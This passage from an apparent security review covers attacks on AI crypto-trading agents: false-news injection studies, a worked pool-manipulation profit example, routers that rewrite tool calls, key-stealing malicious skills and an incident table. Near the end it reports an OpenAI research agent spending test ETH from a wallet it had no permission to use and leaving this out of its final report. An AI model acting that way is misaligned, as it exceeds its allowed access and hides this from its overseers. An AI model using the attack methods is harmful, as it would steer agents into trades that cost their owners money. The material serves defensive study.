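Small changes in wording could undo the effect. Wang and Saxena took a version of the arrest report that always succeeded and removed either its source ("federal investigators") or the words that made it urgent ("BREAKING", "this morning"), and success fell to 0%. They conclude that the agent responds more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself. The evidence is thin, because the fall to 0% comes from one text on one stock with five runs per wording. They also count "trading halt" as a source, but a halt is itself news, so removing the phrase changes the content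 as well as the presentation.

The agent's planned action mattered more than the technique. Without an attack, it would have bought five of the 15 stocks and done nothing about the other ten. False indicators succeeded in 91% of runs where the agent planned to do nothing and in 12% where it planned to buy. An invented panel of good signals can start a purchase, but it gives an agent that already plans to buy no reason to change its plan. False facts succeeded in 69% of runs where the agent planned to do nothing and in 100% where it planned to buy. Good news also worked better than matching bad news. A false report of strong earnings succeeded 71% of the time and one of weak earnings 22%, probably because an agent with no shares can buy on good news but can do little about bad news.

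Stronger models resisted only some of these attacks. In a smaller test on five stocks, false facts succeeded against GPT-4o in 93% of cases and against GPT-5 in 43%. These tests placed the false item under a label that marked it as adversarial, which probably made it easier to resist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item, but the same items changed its decision 46% of the time when they appeared as ordinary headlines. Three other models changed their decisions in 60% to 72% of the unlabelled trials, although these trials used the 12 texts that had worked best on the researchers' own agent.

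### How far to trust the 62%

The 10,000 figure counts model calls. The main comparison uses a single trading day, so it covers only 15 distinct market situations, each repeated many times. Wang and Saxena accept this by treating stocks as the independent unit. On that basis, even 15 successes out of 15 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%.

Their definition of success is broad, but about 95% of the successes changed the action rather than just the number of shares. Among texts based on specific events, 87% of successes went in the direction the attacker wanted. A bigger problem is that the agent's prompt describes selling as a way to close a position. If an agent that owns nothing switches from HOLD to SELL, the attack may therefore count as a success even though no shares change hands.

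In a two-month simulation on six stocks, with $10,000 of the owner's money and $10,000 of borrowed money, each false bullish item led the agent to place orders worth about $16,000. A sustained bullish campaign left the account $1,309 better off on average than no attack, mainly because one stock rose sharply, while a bearish campaign left it $309 worse off. The attacker controlled the direction of the agent's trades, but whether the owner lost money depended on how prices moved. The bullish campaign still increased the owner's risk, enlarging the account's largest fall from its peak by 7.9 percentage points.

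Using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, probably raises the attack's success rate. Wang and Saxena justify the choice by arguing that trading on news requires a fast, cheap model. But their agent decides only once a day, using daily prices, which leaves a company plenty of time to deny a false report. They did not test what happens when genuine reports contradict the false one.

The comparison with instruction-style attacks doesn't carry over well to other agents. The 14% figure comes from an agent that can only recommend trades, so it doesn't show how often a wallet agent would obey an order to send funds. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no such gap even among trading agents. The study tested a team of agents on Bitcoin and four large US stocks in the first quarter of 2026. False news in 10% of the articles changed 21.8% of decisions to SELL and 19.1%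 to BUY, counting only days when the team would otherwise have decided differently. Hidden instructions in social-media posts succeeded slightly more often, at 29.8% and 24.0%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The study counted an attack as successful only if it produced the attacker's chosen decision, a stricter test than counting any change.

### Bitcoin, altered headlines and false prices

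In *AutoRedTrader*, the study closest to crypto trading, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent that traded Bitcoin on 60 days in March and April 2023. Their software made small changes to real news, such as altering a figure or cause, and discarded versions that strayed too far from the original or that a detector would probably catch. It then used the agent's decisions to choose later changes. The attack altered 16 of the 60 decisions (26.67%), or 11 when the agent also received a summary of past price movements.

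That rate is lower than Wang and Saxena's, although the attacker had far more advantages. False items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved. The attack also added a prompt to the agent's instructions that encouraged a bias such as overconfidence, which someone with only a social-media account couldn't do. Without that prompt, the attack changed 14 decisions.

The agent's return fell only slightly, from 23.50% without the attack to 22.27% with it. Three other attack methods changed fewer decisions, and the agent returned 40% to 53% under them, far higher than with no attack. A few well-timed trades can determine the return over 60 days, so it is a poor measure of how badly false news misled the agent.

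*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested trading agents over one month on about 100 Nasdaq stocks. An agent that chose its own tools returned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% with invented news, so the false reports left it worse off than having no news. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, returned 5.83% with invented news and spread its money more widely. The paper gives no attack-free return alongside that figure, so the effect of the attack on the second agent is unclear. The test also left out fees and slippage.

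They then tried false prices, replacing the agent's data tools with a server that behaved normally until a set date and then reported an invented crash and quick recovery. The agent bought heavily during the false crash and sold everything the next day. Unlike posting false news, this attack requires control of one of the agent's tools.

Altered text can also target software without deceiving people. Wang and Saxena report that Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov altered one day's headlines with invisible text and lookalike characters that computers read differently. In the worst case, this cut a trading system's annual return by 17.7 percentage points. Only some of these changes count as information injection, since a garbled headline need not contain a false claim.

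### Several agents instead of one

Developers often divide trading among several agents, such as analyst agents that read different material and a trading agent that acts on their reports. Wang and Saxena sent one false text of each kind through three such designs, on eight stocks with five runs each.

| Design | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Reads everything and decides | 75% |
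| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to the trader | 28% |
| Star | Three analysts report to an aggregator, who reports to the trader | 9% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views twice, then the trader acts | 74% |

In every run of every design, the false story reappeared in at least one agent's output. In the star, the trader received a cautious summary and usually declined to act. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to each other until it looked like agreement. However, with real news, the star traded on only one stock in eight, as did the single agent. The sample is too small to rule out that the star is slightly more reluctant to trade on anything.

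Na and colleagues got different results when they misled only the news analyst in a team of three. The next table shows how often false news produced the decision the attacker wanted.

| Design | GPT-4.1, SELL | GPT-4.1, BUY | Qwen3-235B, SELL | Qwen3-235B, BUY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise their reports, then average | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
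| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One decision-maker reads all the reports | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

A majority vote protected GPT-4.1 almost completely against false bad news but hardly at all against false good news. On 44.6% of the days when the attacker wanted a purchase, at least one of the other analysts already favoured buying, so misleading one analyst was enough to produce a majority. The Qwen figures for BUY are less reliable because Qwen chose to buy on most days even without an attack, which left only 45 to 106 cases per design.

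Here too, the money lost was not proportional to the number of changed decisions. In the original team, a single attempt with false news raised the value of a $100,000 portfolio by an average of $4. A sustained attack did more harm. When the team used a majority vote and GPT-4.1, false good news cut its lead over simply holding the assets from 12.27 percentage points to 0.27.

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, fed false negative social-media posts about Apple to trading systems running on GPT-4o mini, in a test covering one month of 2021. The false posts made up 15% to 75% of the posts each system read. A single agent lost 5 to 6 percentage points of return, while two designs that forced the system to compare conflicting evidence lost at most 1.3 points. In one, separate agents argued for buying and for selling. In the other, three agents each read a different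 pair of sources, such as company accounts and news. Tests with a small Qwen model gave the same ranking. Because the study covered only one stock in one month, it is unclear how the designs would do in a falling market, where the false bad news might have saved money.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A second agent helps when it has evidence the attacker did not write and that evidence carries some weight in the final decision. Having three analysts read the same false story adds little protection.

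### What changes with a thinly traded token

These experiments used Bitcoin and mostly large US stocks, not thinly traded tokens, and Na and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for assets with less news coverage. Models would probably still tend to believe a well-worded report about a thinly traded token, but the resulting trades would move the price much more. Wang and Saxena estimate that a misled agent's $16,000 order would cost $5 to $20 in slippage even in a thinly traded stock. In a pool that pairs a token with 100 ETH, at 3,000 USDC per ETH, the same order would raise the token's price by about 11%.

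That lets an attacker profit from misled agents with little capital. Suppose a pool charges no fees and holds 100 ETH and 1,000,000 tokens, so the product of the balances is 100,000,000.

1. The attacker buys tokens with 10 ETH. The pool now has 110 ETH and 909,091 tokens, and the attacker has 90,909 tokens.
2. The attacker posts false good news, and misled agents buy with 40 ETH in total. The pool now has 150 ETH and 666,667 tokens, and the agents have 242,424.
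3. The attacker sells the 90,909 tokens. The pool now has 757,576 tokens, so it must hold 132 ETH, and it pays the attacker 18.

The attacker has gained 8 ETH at the agents' expense, but the agents may not notice at first. At the pool's new price, their tokens appear to be worth about 42 ETH, more than the 40 ETH they paid. But selling them all would push the price down, and they would get back only 32 ETH.

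If no agent responds to the post and nobody else trades, the attacker can sell the tokens back for 10 ETH, so a failed attempt costs only fees. The profit depends on the size of the agents' orders compared with the pool. In a pool with 10,000 ETH and 100 million tokens, the same trades would earn the attacker 0.08 ETH, and a 0.3% fee on each of the attacker's two trades would take about three-quarters of that. At 3,000 USDC per ETH, eight agents with the buying power in Wang and Saxena's simulation could supply the 40 ETH.

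Slippage limits protect some agents but not others. An agent that spent 40 ETH in a single order would receive 27% fewer tokens than the quoted price implied, and a reasonable limit would block the trade. If 40 agents each spent 1 ETH one after another, each with a fresh price quote, none would have slippage above 1%. If they all got their quotes at the same moment and allowed 5% slippage, only the first three orders would go through. The other agents would still end up buying if they got new quotes and tried again.

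A thin pool also weakens the defence that helped the Bitcoin agent. In the example, the attacker's own purchase raises the token's price by 21% before the false news appears. An agent that checks the story against recent prices will find a rising market, which seems to confirm it. An attacker would have to move an enormous market to do the same with Bitcoin. The pool's price is genuine, so an accurate data feed doesn't help, and if the token trades nowhere else, the agent has no other price to compare it with. Contracts that lend against a pool's price have the same weakness.

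Independent reports are also scarcer. A listed company files accounts with a regulator, and several newsrooms would look into its chief executive's arrest, but the only source of information about a small token may be its creator's posts. Some claims about tokens are easier to check than claims about stocks. For example, a theft from a project's treasury leaves a transaction on the ledger that an agent can look for if it knows the treasury's address, but a promised partnership or exchange listing leaves no such record.

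### Could a filter catch the false story?

Wang and Saxena argue that no filter that uses only the text of a news item can separate a convincing fake from real breaking news. A false report of an arrest can have the same words as a true one, so the filter must treat both the same way. If it blocks fake and genuine reports at the same rate, the share of fakes among those it lets through doesn't change.

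The argument is sound for convincing fakes, but some texts in their test stated the conclusion the agent was meant to draw, for example that the stock looked attractive, and a filter could look for that. An agent could also ignore every unconfirmed report of a dramatic event. It would then miss some true stories, but an agent that trades once a day may lose little by waiting for confirmation. Waiting mainly hurts owners who want to trade within seconds. Wang and Saxena therefore propose comparing defences by how many attacks still succeed when each defence blocks the same share of genuine news.

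Their other proposals use information from outside the text. One is to act only on claims that the company or project has published through a verified channel. As with signed memories, a valid signature doesn't make the statement true, and the false White House report of 2013 came from a genuine Associated Press account. An agent with this rule would also react later than its competitors, because genuine early reports often come from journalists or witnesses.

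Cross-checking works only if the sources are independent. Texts that merely claimed several sources succeeded in about 62% of runs, and an attacker with several accounts could make such a claim more convincing. Models can also check a story against market data they already have, but not reliably. GPT-4o rejected all the false indicators in the five-stock test, while GPT-5 accepted 60% of them. Neither model had data that could contradict a report of an arrest. Wang and Saxena did not test checks across separate news feeds, so the star design's 9% is their only measured result for a defence of this kind.

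Position limits don't require anyone to work out whether the story is true. In the example, if ordinary code outside the model had cut each agent's purchase to a tenth, the agents would have spent 4 ETH, and the attacker would have gained about 0.7 ETH instead of 8. The limit also reduces the owner's profit when the news is real. Wang and Saxena suggest allowing larger trades as the evidence improves, which would reduce that loss, but someone then has to score the evidence. A limit on each agent also doesn't restrict how many agents read the post.

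### No documented live case

Wang and Saxena, Na and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Sua and colleagues all ran their attacks on historical data. None of them documents a live loss caused by false news misleading an AI trading agent. Na and colleagues mention six-figure losses by live agents, but attribute them to an unguarded action and to inputs that steered an agent into sending funds to an attacker.

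The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The agent sends no money to a stranger, so its owner may see only a bad trade. The ledger would show the attacker buying before the agents and selling after them, which many honest traders also do. An investigator trying to confirm an attack would need the agent's logs, to see which post it read before it bought, and evidence linking the post's author to the address that sold.

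## Compromised tools, model routers and control panels

Planting false news works only if it fools the model, but an attacker doesn't need to fool the model if they control something the agent depends on, such as a tool, the service that carries its messages to the model or the operator's control panel. A perfectly careful model would prevent losses from prompt injection but not from this kind of attack. For example, a model that never obeyed strangers would have refused the request on X that led an ElizaOS agent to send ETH, but it could not have refused a transfer that someone added to its answer after it had finished.

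A malicious tool can give the model harmful instructions or feed it false data. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) describes a tool that looks up the price of ETH through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The tool included an added instruction to report a price 10% too low, and attacks of this type succeeded in 64% of tests. This is a prompt injection delivered through a tool, since a careful model would have ignored the instruction. If the tool had returned the wrong number, as the hijacked price server in *TradeTrap* did, even a careful model would have worked with a false price.

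### How a router changes an answer

Model routers pass requests to several model providers. Developers use them to reach many models through one account, to save money, or to get access where providers don't sell directly. The agent's owner enters the router's address in the settings in place of the provider's. The encrypted connection then ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider, so the router can read every message without breaking any encryption.

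Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, write a model's reply as r = (x, c). Here x is the text a person reads, and c is the structured part that names a tool and its inputs. The agent's software acts on c. Suppose a user asks an agent to sell 10 ETH in the pool from the earlier example, which holds 100 ETH and 300,000 USDC:

1. The model replies with a correct tool call that sells 10 ETH for at least 27,000 USDC.
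2. The router changes the minimum to zero and leaves x alone, so the user still reads "at least 27,000".
3. The agent's software checks that c has the right format, which it does, and passes it to the signer.
4. The router's operator front-runs the sale. The agent receives 22,727 USDC from a trade that the original minimum would have blocked.

The agent has no other copy of the reply to compare with the one it receives. The router can also have the same model reword the explanation to match the altered reply, which removes any clash of style.

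Luo and colleagues tested such changes on Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated tasks for ten kinds of agent. Changing one field diverted the agent in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for direct prompt injection. They warn that the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a prompt injection has to persuade the model and the router skips that stage. The rate still varied from 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% for MiniMax-M2.5, probably because an agent reads the result of each action before it chooses the next, so a careful model can change course. If the altered action were a single irreversible transfer, the agent would see the result too late to stop it.

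### The test of 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for routers that do this. They bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify storefronts, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the method. Liu's team opened an account on each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sealed test environment. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. They also sent bait through the routers, including credentials for Amazon's cloud service (AWS) and the private key of an Ethereum wallet with a small balance.

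| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put an attacker's command or software package into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only after a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a planted AWS credential after it passed through | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted wallet after its key passed through | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other acted maliciously only when the agent ran commands without human approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. A user who tried either router for an afternoon could easily have found nothing wrong, so the sample may contain more than nine malicious routers.

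The wallet theft cost the researchers less than $50. MetaTrader's *Crypto Security Faces New Test As Rogue AI Agents Emerge* reports that Chaofan Shou, one of the paper's authors, claimed on X that a router had drained $500,000 from a client's wallet. The post identifies no transaction, and the paper's own finding is the small theft, so the larger one should not be treated as established.

The sample also provides little evidence about routers in general. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) notes that it came from grey markets, where bad operators are most likely, and leaves out established companies and corporate systems. The sample also doesn't show that paying makes a router safer. If paid routers leaked credentials as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would still contain no cases about 30% of the time. The credential thefts are also hard to attribute to one operator, because a router may forward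 requests to another router. The owner configures only the first, and anyone along the chain could have read the bait.

Liu and colleagues showed how easily an outsider can join such a chain. They set up decoy routers with weak security, and other people's traffic soon flowed through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent already ran commands without asking anyone. The users probably didn't know that their requests passed through a stranger's computer.

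### Safeguards on the agent's side

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents would block altered tool calls. They wrote 400 harmful calls and had a router insert each one into three software tasks, for 1,200 runs per set-up. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls.

Stricter settings made no difference. Claude Code has a planning mode in which it should only read files, but that rule is in the prompt, and the software that runs the calls doesn't enforce it. Some agents send risky actions to a second model for review, but those requests went through the same router. When Fu and colleagues gave the reviewer a direct connection, it blocked between 39% and 64% of the harmful calls, depending on the reviewing model and how well the router had disguised the change.

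An allowlist of internet domains and software packages blocked 31% to 44% of attacks in Fu and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues had reported that a similar filter blocked every attack until the attacker used an approved domain, after which it blocked none. The results probably differ because the attacks in the earlier test fetched something from an unapproved source, while Fu and colleagues also inserted faulty code and made other changes that involve no outside source.

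Both studies used coding agents, and neither measured altered payments. But a coding agent's tools can run any command on its owner's computer, so an altered tool call can search that computer for a wallet key.

### Skills and packages that steal keys

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that a user adds to an agent to teach it a task. OpenClaw, the open-source agent from the memory experiments, has a public skill registry called ClawHub. Between 27 and 29 January 2026, attackers uploaded at least 14 malicious skills that posed as crypto trading or wallet tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*. Many more followed within days, in a campaign that Koi Security named ClawHavoc.

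Researchers disagree on the total. The Hacker News (2026) reported 341, Paubox cites Paul McCarty's count of 386, and SlowMist found over 400 samples. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* traces its much higher figure to 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. The counts overlap, so they should not be added together. They also measure uploads, and the number of victims could be far higher or lower.

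More than 100 of the ClawHavoc skills posed as crypto tools, such as wallets for the Solana blockchain, SC Media reports. McCarty told The Hacker News that the skills got users to run commands that installed malware. The malware stole wallet private keys, exchange API keys (which let software trade on an account) and browser passwords. A few skills worked differently, including one that posed as a weather tool and copied credentials from OpenClaw's configuration file.

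A careful model offers little protection here, since the malware runs outside it. The user was deceived into following the instructions, much as with a fake trading app, except that the skill came from a registry the user associated with their own agent. ClawHub did little to justify that trust. VPN Central reports that any GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* reports that OpenClaw's developers admitted they could not review submissions fast enough.

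Attackers also targeted software that developers already used. In March 2026, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source model router, on the registry from which Python programmers install packages. Fu and colleagues note that these versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, collected credentials and wallets. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the attack to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one, while Crosley traces it to a stolen publishing token. If Crosley is right, the malicious versions appeared under the project's real name, so checking the name would not have exposed them.

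### The AIXBT theft

AIXBT is a bot that posts commentary about crypto markets on X. It runs on Virtuals Protocol, a platform for AI agents that have their own tokens. On 18 March 2025 it lost about 55.5 ETH, then worth about $106,000. Digital Money Box's *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* reproduces the main source on the loss, a statement by the bot's pseudonymous maintainer, rxbt.

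According to rxbt, a hacker got into the dashboard that controls AIXBT at 2 a.m. UTC and queued two malicious replies, which led to the loss from a "simulacrum wallet". *Hacker Steals 55 ETH by Exploiting AI Crypto Bot Dashboard* (The Shib Daily, 2025) reports that Simulacrum AI, another agent platform, posted that it had sent a 55.5 ETH tip to an X account called 0xhungusman. Invezz (2025) describes a feature that carried out blockchain actions directly from AIXBT's posts.

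Together, these suggest that the replies went out under AIXBT's name and that Simulacrum treated them as the owner's orders, though the second point is an inference. If it is right, the wallet had the same weakness as Grok's, where a post from the right account was enough to move money. The attacker in the Grok case got a chatbot to write the post, while the attacker here wrote it directly.

Much of the coverage instead suggested that the AI had been tricked. Invezz wrote that the hacker manipulated it into approving the transfers. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the hack to "malicious prompts", and the title of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* refers to alleged fraudulent prompts. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes rxbt's denial of any "agent manipulation"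 but also suggests that the attacker coaxed the bot through social media posts. The Block also took the bot's phrase "simu wallet" to mean a simulation wallet, although the ETH was real.

The maintainer had a motive to play down the problem, because AIXBT's token fell more than 21% that day. Nobody had published a detailed technical account when The Block's article appeared. His response is consistent with a break-in, since he moved the bot to new servers, replaced its keys and paused access to the dashboard. Even if the hacker only queued instructions and the model wrote the replies, the instructions would have come through the operator's own panel, and a model that obeys its operator would have followed them. A careful model would not have prevented the loss in either case.

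Calling the theft a prompt injection therefore points owners to the wrong remedy. A better model or a filter on incoming posts would not have prevented it, but a second check before the payment might have. The label also wrongly adds this case to the short list of real thefts by prompt injection.

An outsider can gain similar access without breaking in if a developer leaves a credential where others can find it. *PAT-tastrophe* describes an exposed personal access token (PAT) in the Virtuals ecosystem. A PAT is a long password that lets software act for a developer on a code-hosting site. Depending on the token's permissions, whoever finds it may be able to read private code, collect other keys left in that code, or change the code that agents run. If the change alters an agent's fixed instructions, the model has no older copy to compare them with.

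### Which measures address which attack

Four ordinary measures cover most of these cases, but none covers them all.

| Attack | Signed responses | Pinned versions | Separated credentials | Isolated signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router alters a tool call | Stop it | No effect | Can cap the loss | No effect unless the signer has its own limits |
| Router copies a wallet key | No effect | No effect | Can cap the loss | Stops it, since no key is in the traffic |
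| Malicious update to a package | No effect | Stop it if the pinned version is clean | Can cap the loss | Protects the key |
| Malicious skill | No effect | Stop later changes only | Can cap the loss | Protects the key |
| Attacker in the control panel | No effect | No effect | Could stop the payment | No effect unless the signer has its own limits |

The model provider could sign each tool call with its own key, and a small program beside the agent would check the signature before anything ran. Luo and colleagues built such a system, sign-c. Routers often reorder or reformat a reply for harmless reasons, so the signature covers only the tool calls and the reason the model stopped. It is also tied to one request and one turn, which prevents a router from reusing an old reply. If a provider is known to sign, the program rejects any unsigned reply. In tests, sign-c rejected every altered reply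 and no legitimate ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time.

Providers would have to sign their tool calls, and Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that did. A signature also can't keep a router from reading the request. As with signed memories, it proves only the origin, so the provider would also sign a transfer that a prompt injection had caused. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) and *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) propose running the router inside sealed hardware that can prove which code it runs, and the first also aims to keep the router's operator from reading the traffic. Owners who can connect directly to the provider avoid the problem without new technology.

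A developer can pin each package to an exact version and a digest of its files, so that the installer refuses anything else. Developers who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have received the malicious releases. But pinning also blocks fixes. Crosley describes a LiteLLM flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to a destination of their choice. The fix came out in August 2026, but an installation pinned to an older version would still have the flaw.

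In July 2026, a malicious skill on a different registry, skills.sh, passed 1.7 million installations, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The hosts removed it within 12 hours of being told, but they couldn't withdraw the copies already on users' machines. A digest can't help if the file was harmful from the start, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that such checks miss harm that lies in the meaning of a skill's text.

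*Separated credentials.* Each part of the system gets its own credential, with only the permissions it needs. On the reconstruction above, AIXBT's dashboard login could publish posts, and a post could move money. If payments had needed separate approval, the login alone would have let the hacker publish the two replies but not move money. Google Cloud notes that most crypto MCP servers work only if the user gives them a private key. It describes an alternative in which the agent has its own key and the user grants it a limited allowance, so a thief can take no more than the allowance.

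Helius describes a Solana trading bot that keeps its key in a separate signing service, as MetaMask's server wallets do. Malware on the agent's computer would find no key to copy, but it could still request signatures for as long as it had the agent's access, so the signer needs its own limits.

The security firm SlowMist has published guidance for trading agents, including *Seven Deadly Threats to AI Agents Revealed* (2026), written with the exchange Bitget. The threats include malicious skills, prompt injection and tampering with the software that sets the order of an agent's tasks, according to Coinlive. SlowMist's review framework treats every outside input as "untrusted until verified" and gives checks to make before installing a skill or MCP server. A related framework adds limits on what an agent may do and checks for on-chain risk, according to MEXC.

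The rule is sound, but it is easier to apply to a new skill than to a router that has worked properly for months. SlowMist distributes its framework as a skill, and Koi Security did the same with a scanner for malicious skills. Users who install either have to trust one skill to judge the others, and disguising a malicious skill as a scanner would be an obvious next step for attackers. ThaiCERT's notice relays advice to run the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer cut off from the user's own files, and to restrict its permissions. These precautions don't depend on spotting the malicious skill.

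## What the recorded incidents show

News coverage tends to file AIXBT's stolen dashboard login, the order that Grok posted and the malicious skills on ClawHub together as "AI crypto hacks", although AI did something different in each. Before anyone can add up what AI agents have lost, they need to separate the cases by the part AI played:

- the target, when an attacker changes what an agent decides or what carries out its decisions
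- the attacker's tool, for example to search a contract for flaws or imitate a voice
- the lure, when an attacker offers a fake agent or add-on to people who want AI to trade for them
- an unprompted actor, when an agent uses someone else's assets and no attacker is involved

"Not shown" in the table means that the theft happened but nobody has published evidence of AI's part in it.

| Date | Incident | AI's part | Loss | Mechanism | Evidence | Recovered |
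|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Freysa | Target | 13.19 ETH, about $47,300 | A player's message redefined the payout function | Strong: public code, prompt and payment | Nothing, under the game's rules |
| 7 March 2025 | Grok's wallet, first transfer | Target | About 4 ETH, roughly $8,000 | A user got Grok to hand over trading fees | Weak: one outlet | None reported |
| 18 March 2025 | AIXBT | Target | 55.5 ETH, about $106,000 | Break-in to the control panel | Fair: the maintainer's statement | None reported |
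| October 2025 | Fee contract on BNB Smart Chain | Not shown | About $1,000 | Contract exploit | Strong for the theft, none for the thief's tools | None reported |
| January–February 2026 | ClawHavoc skills | Lure | Unknown | Users installed malware that stole keys | Strong for the uploads, none for losses | Unknown |
| 31 January 2026 | Step Finance | Not shown | About $40 million | Compromised executives' devices | Strong: company statement and ledger | About $4.7 million |
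| 22 February 2026 | Lobstar Wilde | Target of a request, then its own error | 52.4 million LOBSTAR, about $441,000 at the market price | The agent mistook its whole balance for a new purchase | Strong for the transfer, its creator's word for the cause | None reported |
| Published April 2026 | Router test | Target | Under $50 | Someone used a key that had passed through a router | Strong: researchers planted the wallet | None reported |
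| April–June 2026 | Needle Stealer | Lure | Unknown | A fake trading agent replaced browser wallets | Strong for the malware, none for losses | Unknown |
| 4 May 2026 | Grok and Bankrbot | Target | $150,000–$200,000 | Bankrbot obeyed an order in Grok's reply | Fair: ledger and founder's statement, but a deleted post | 80%, or all of it in another account |
| 19 May 2026 | 14 Bankr wallets | Not shown | At least $170,000 | Unknown, possibly stolen keys | Weak for the cause | Bankr promised refunds |
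| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI test wallet | Unprompted actor | Test ETH with no market value | A model used a published recovery phrase | Good: OpenAI's report on its own logs | None reported |

### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched an agent called Lobstar Wilde on 20 February 2026. He gave it $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to make $1 million. Strangers soon created a token named after it, LOBSTAR, and put 5% of the supply in the agent's wallet. On X, the agent regularly sent small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who asked for help, often with an insult, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*.

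On 22 February, an X user called treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent sent him its entire holding of about 52.4 million LOBSTAR, with a market value of about $441,000. HodlFM (2026) quotes its reply: "If he died tomorrow I would laugh. Please send updates."

David's plea explains very little of this loss. SolanaFloor puts the intended gift at $300 to $320, less than 0.1% of what the agent sent. The agent had been tipping strangers before David wrote, and Pash had deliberately given it desires and autonomy instead of a list of prohibitions. The message hardly counts as a prompt injection, because a small gift to someone begging was roughly what Pash had set the agent up to give.

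Pash later published an explanation of the rest:

1. An earlier session crashed because a tool's name was too long, and the crash kept the software from saving that session's memory.
2. The restarted agent still had its identity files and long-term notes. It had lost the conversation that told it how many tokens it held and where they came from.
3. To make the gift, it bought a small amount of LOBSTAR and then checked its balance.
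4. It saw 52 million tokens, took them all for the new purchase and sent them.

The agent acted on mistaken information about its own past, much as an agent hit by memory injection does, but nobody had planted it.

Another explanation spread faster than Pash's. ForkLog (2026) reported a suggestion by an X user called Branch that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a raw number, making the transfer a thousand times too large. By the next morning, Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) had attributed a similar theory to unnamed observers. In April, BlockEden.xyz (2026) gave a "quantity parsing error" as the cause, without qualification. Pash's account fits the facts better because the agent sent its whole balance, and a thousandfold error would do that only if the intended gift happened to be a thousandth of the balance.

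The only account of what happened inside the software comes from Pash. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The publicity was valuable, since traders exchanged about $42 million of LOBSTAR within 24 hours and the fees helped lift the agent's wallet above $300,000 by the end of the weekend.

The $441,000 also overstates what the tokens would fetch. David sold within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. SolanaFloor reports that he sold them all, while Whale Alert reports that he sold only part. If he sold them all, he got about 9% of the market value. In a constant-product pool, that much slippage requires selling about ten times as many tokens as the pool holds.

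### An agent that helped itself

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model spent test ETH from a wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI had asked it to update a crypto trading prototype and deploy the contracts on Sepolia, an Ethereum testnet where deployment still requires a network fee. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the company had not supplied a funded wallet or given the model permission to spend from one it found. Engadget identifies the model as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol in internal training.

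The model first tried and failed to get free test tokens from developer services. It then turned to recovery phrases, lists of words from which wallet software derives an account's keys. Some phrases are public because developers use them for testing, so anyone can control the accounts behind them. The model wrote a script that checked 362 of these accounts and found one with enough ETH for the fees, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

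The OpenAI agent's logged reasoning included a question about whether using the funds was ethical. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the agent's answer that the ETH was "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia's currency had no value. The agent deployed the contracts, and its final response mentioned neither the borrowed account nor the money it had spent.

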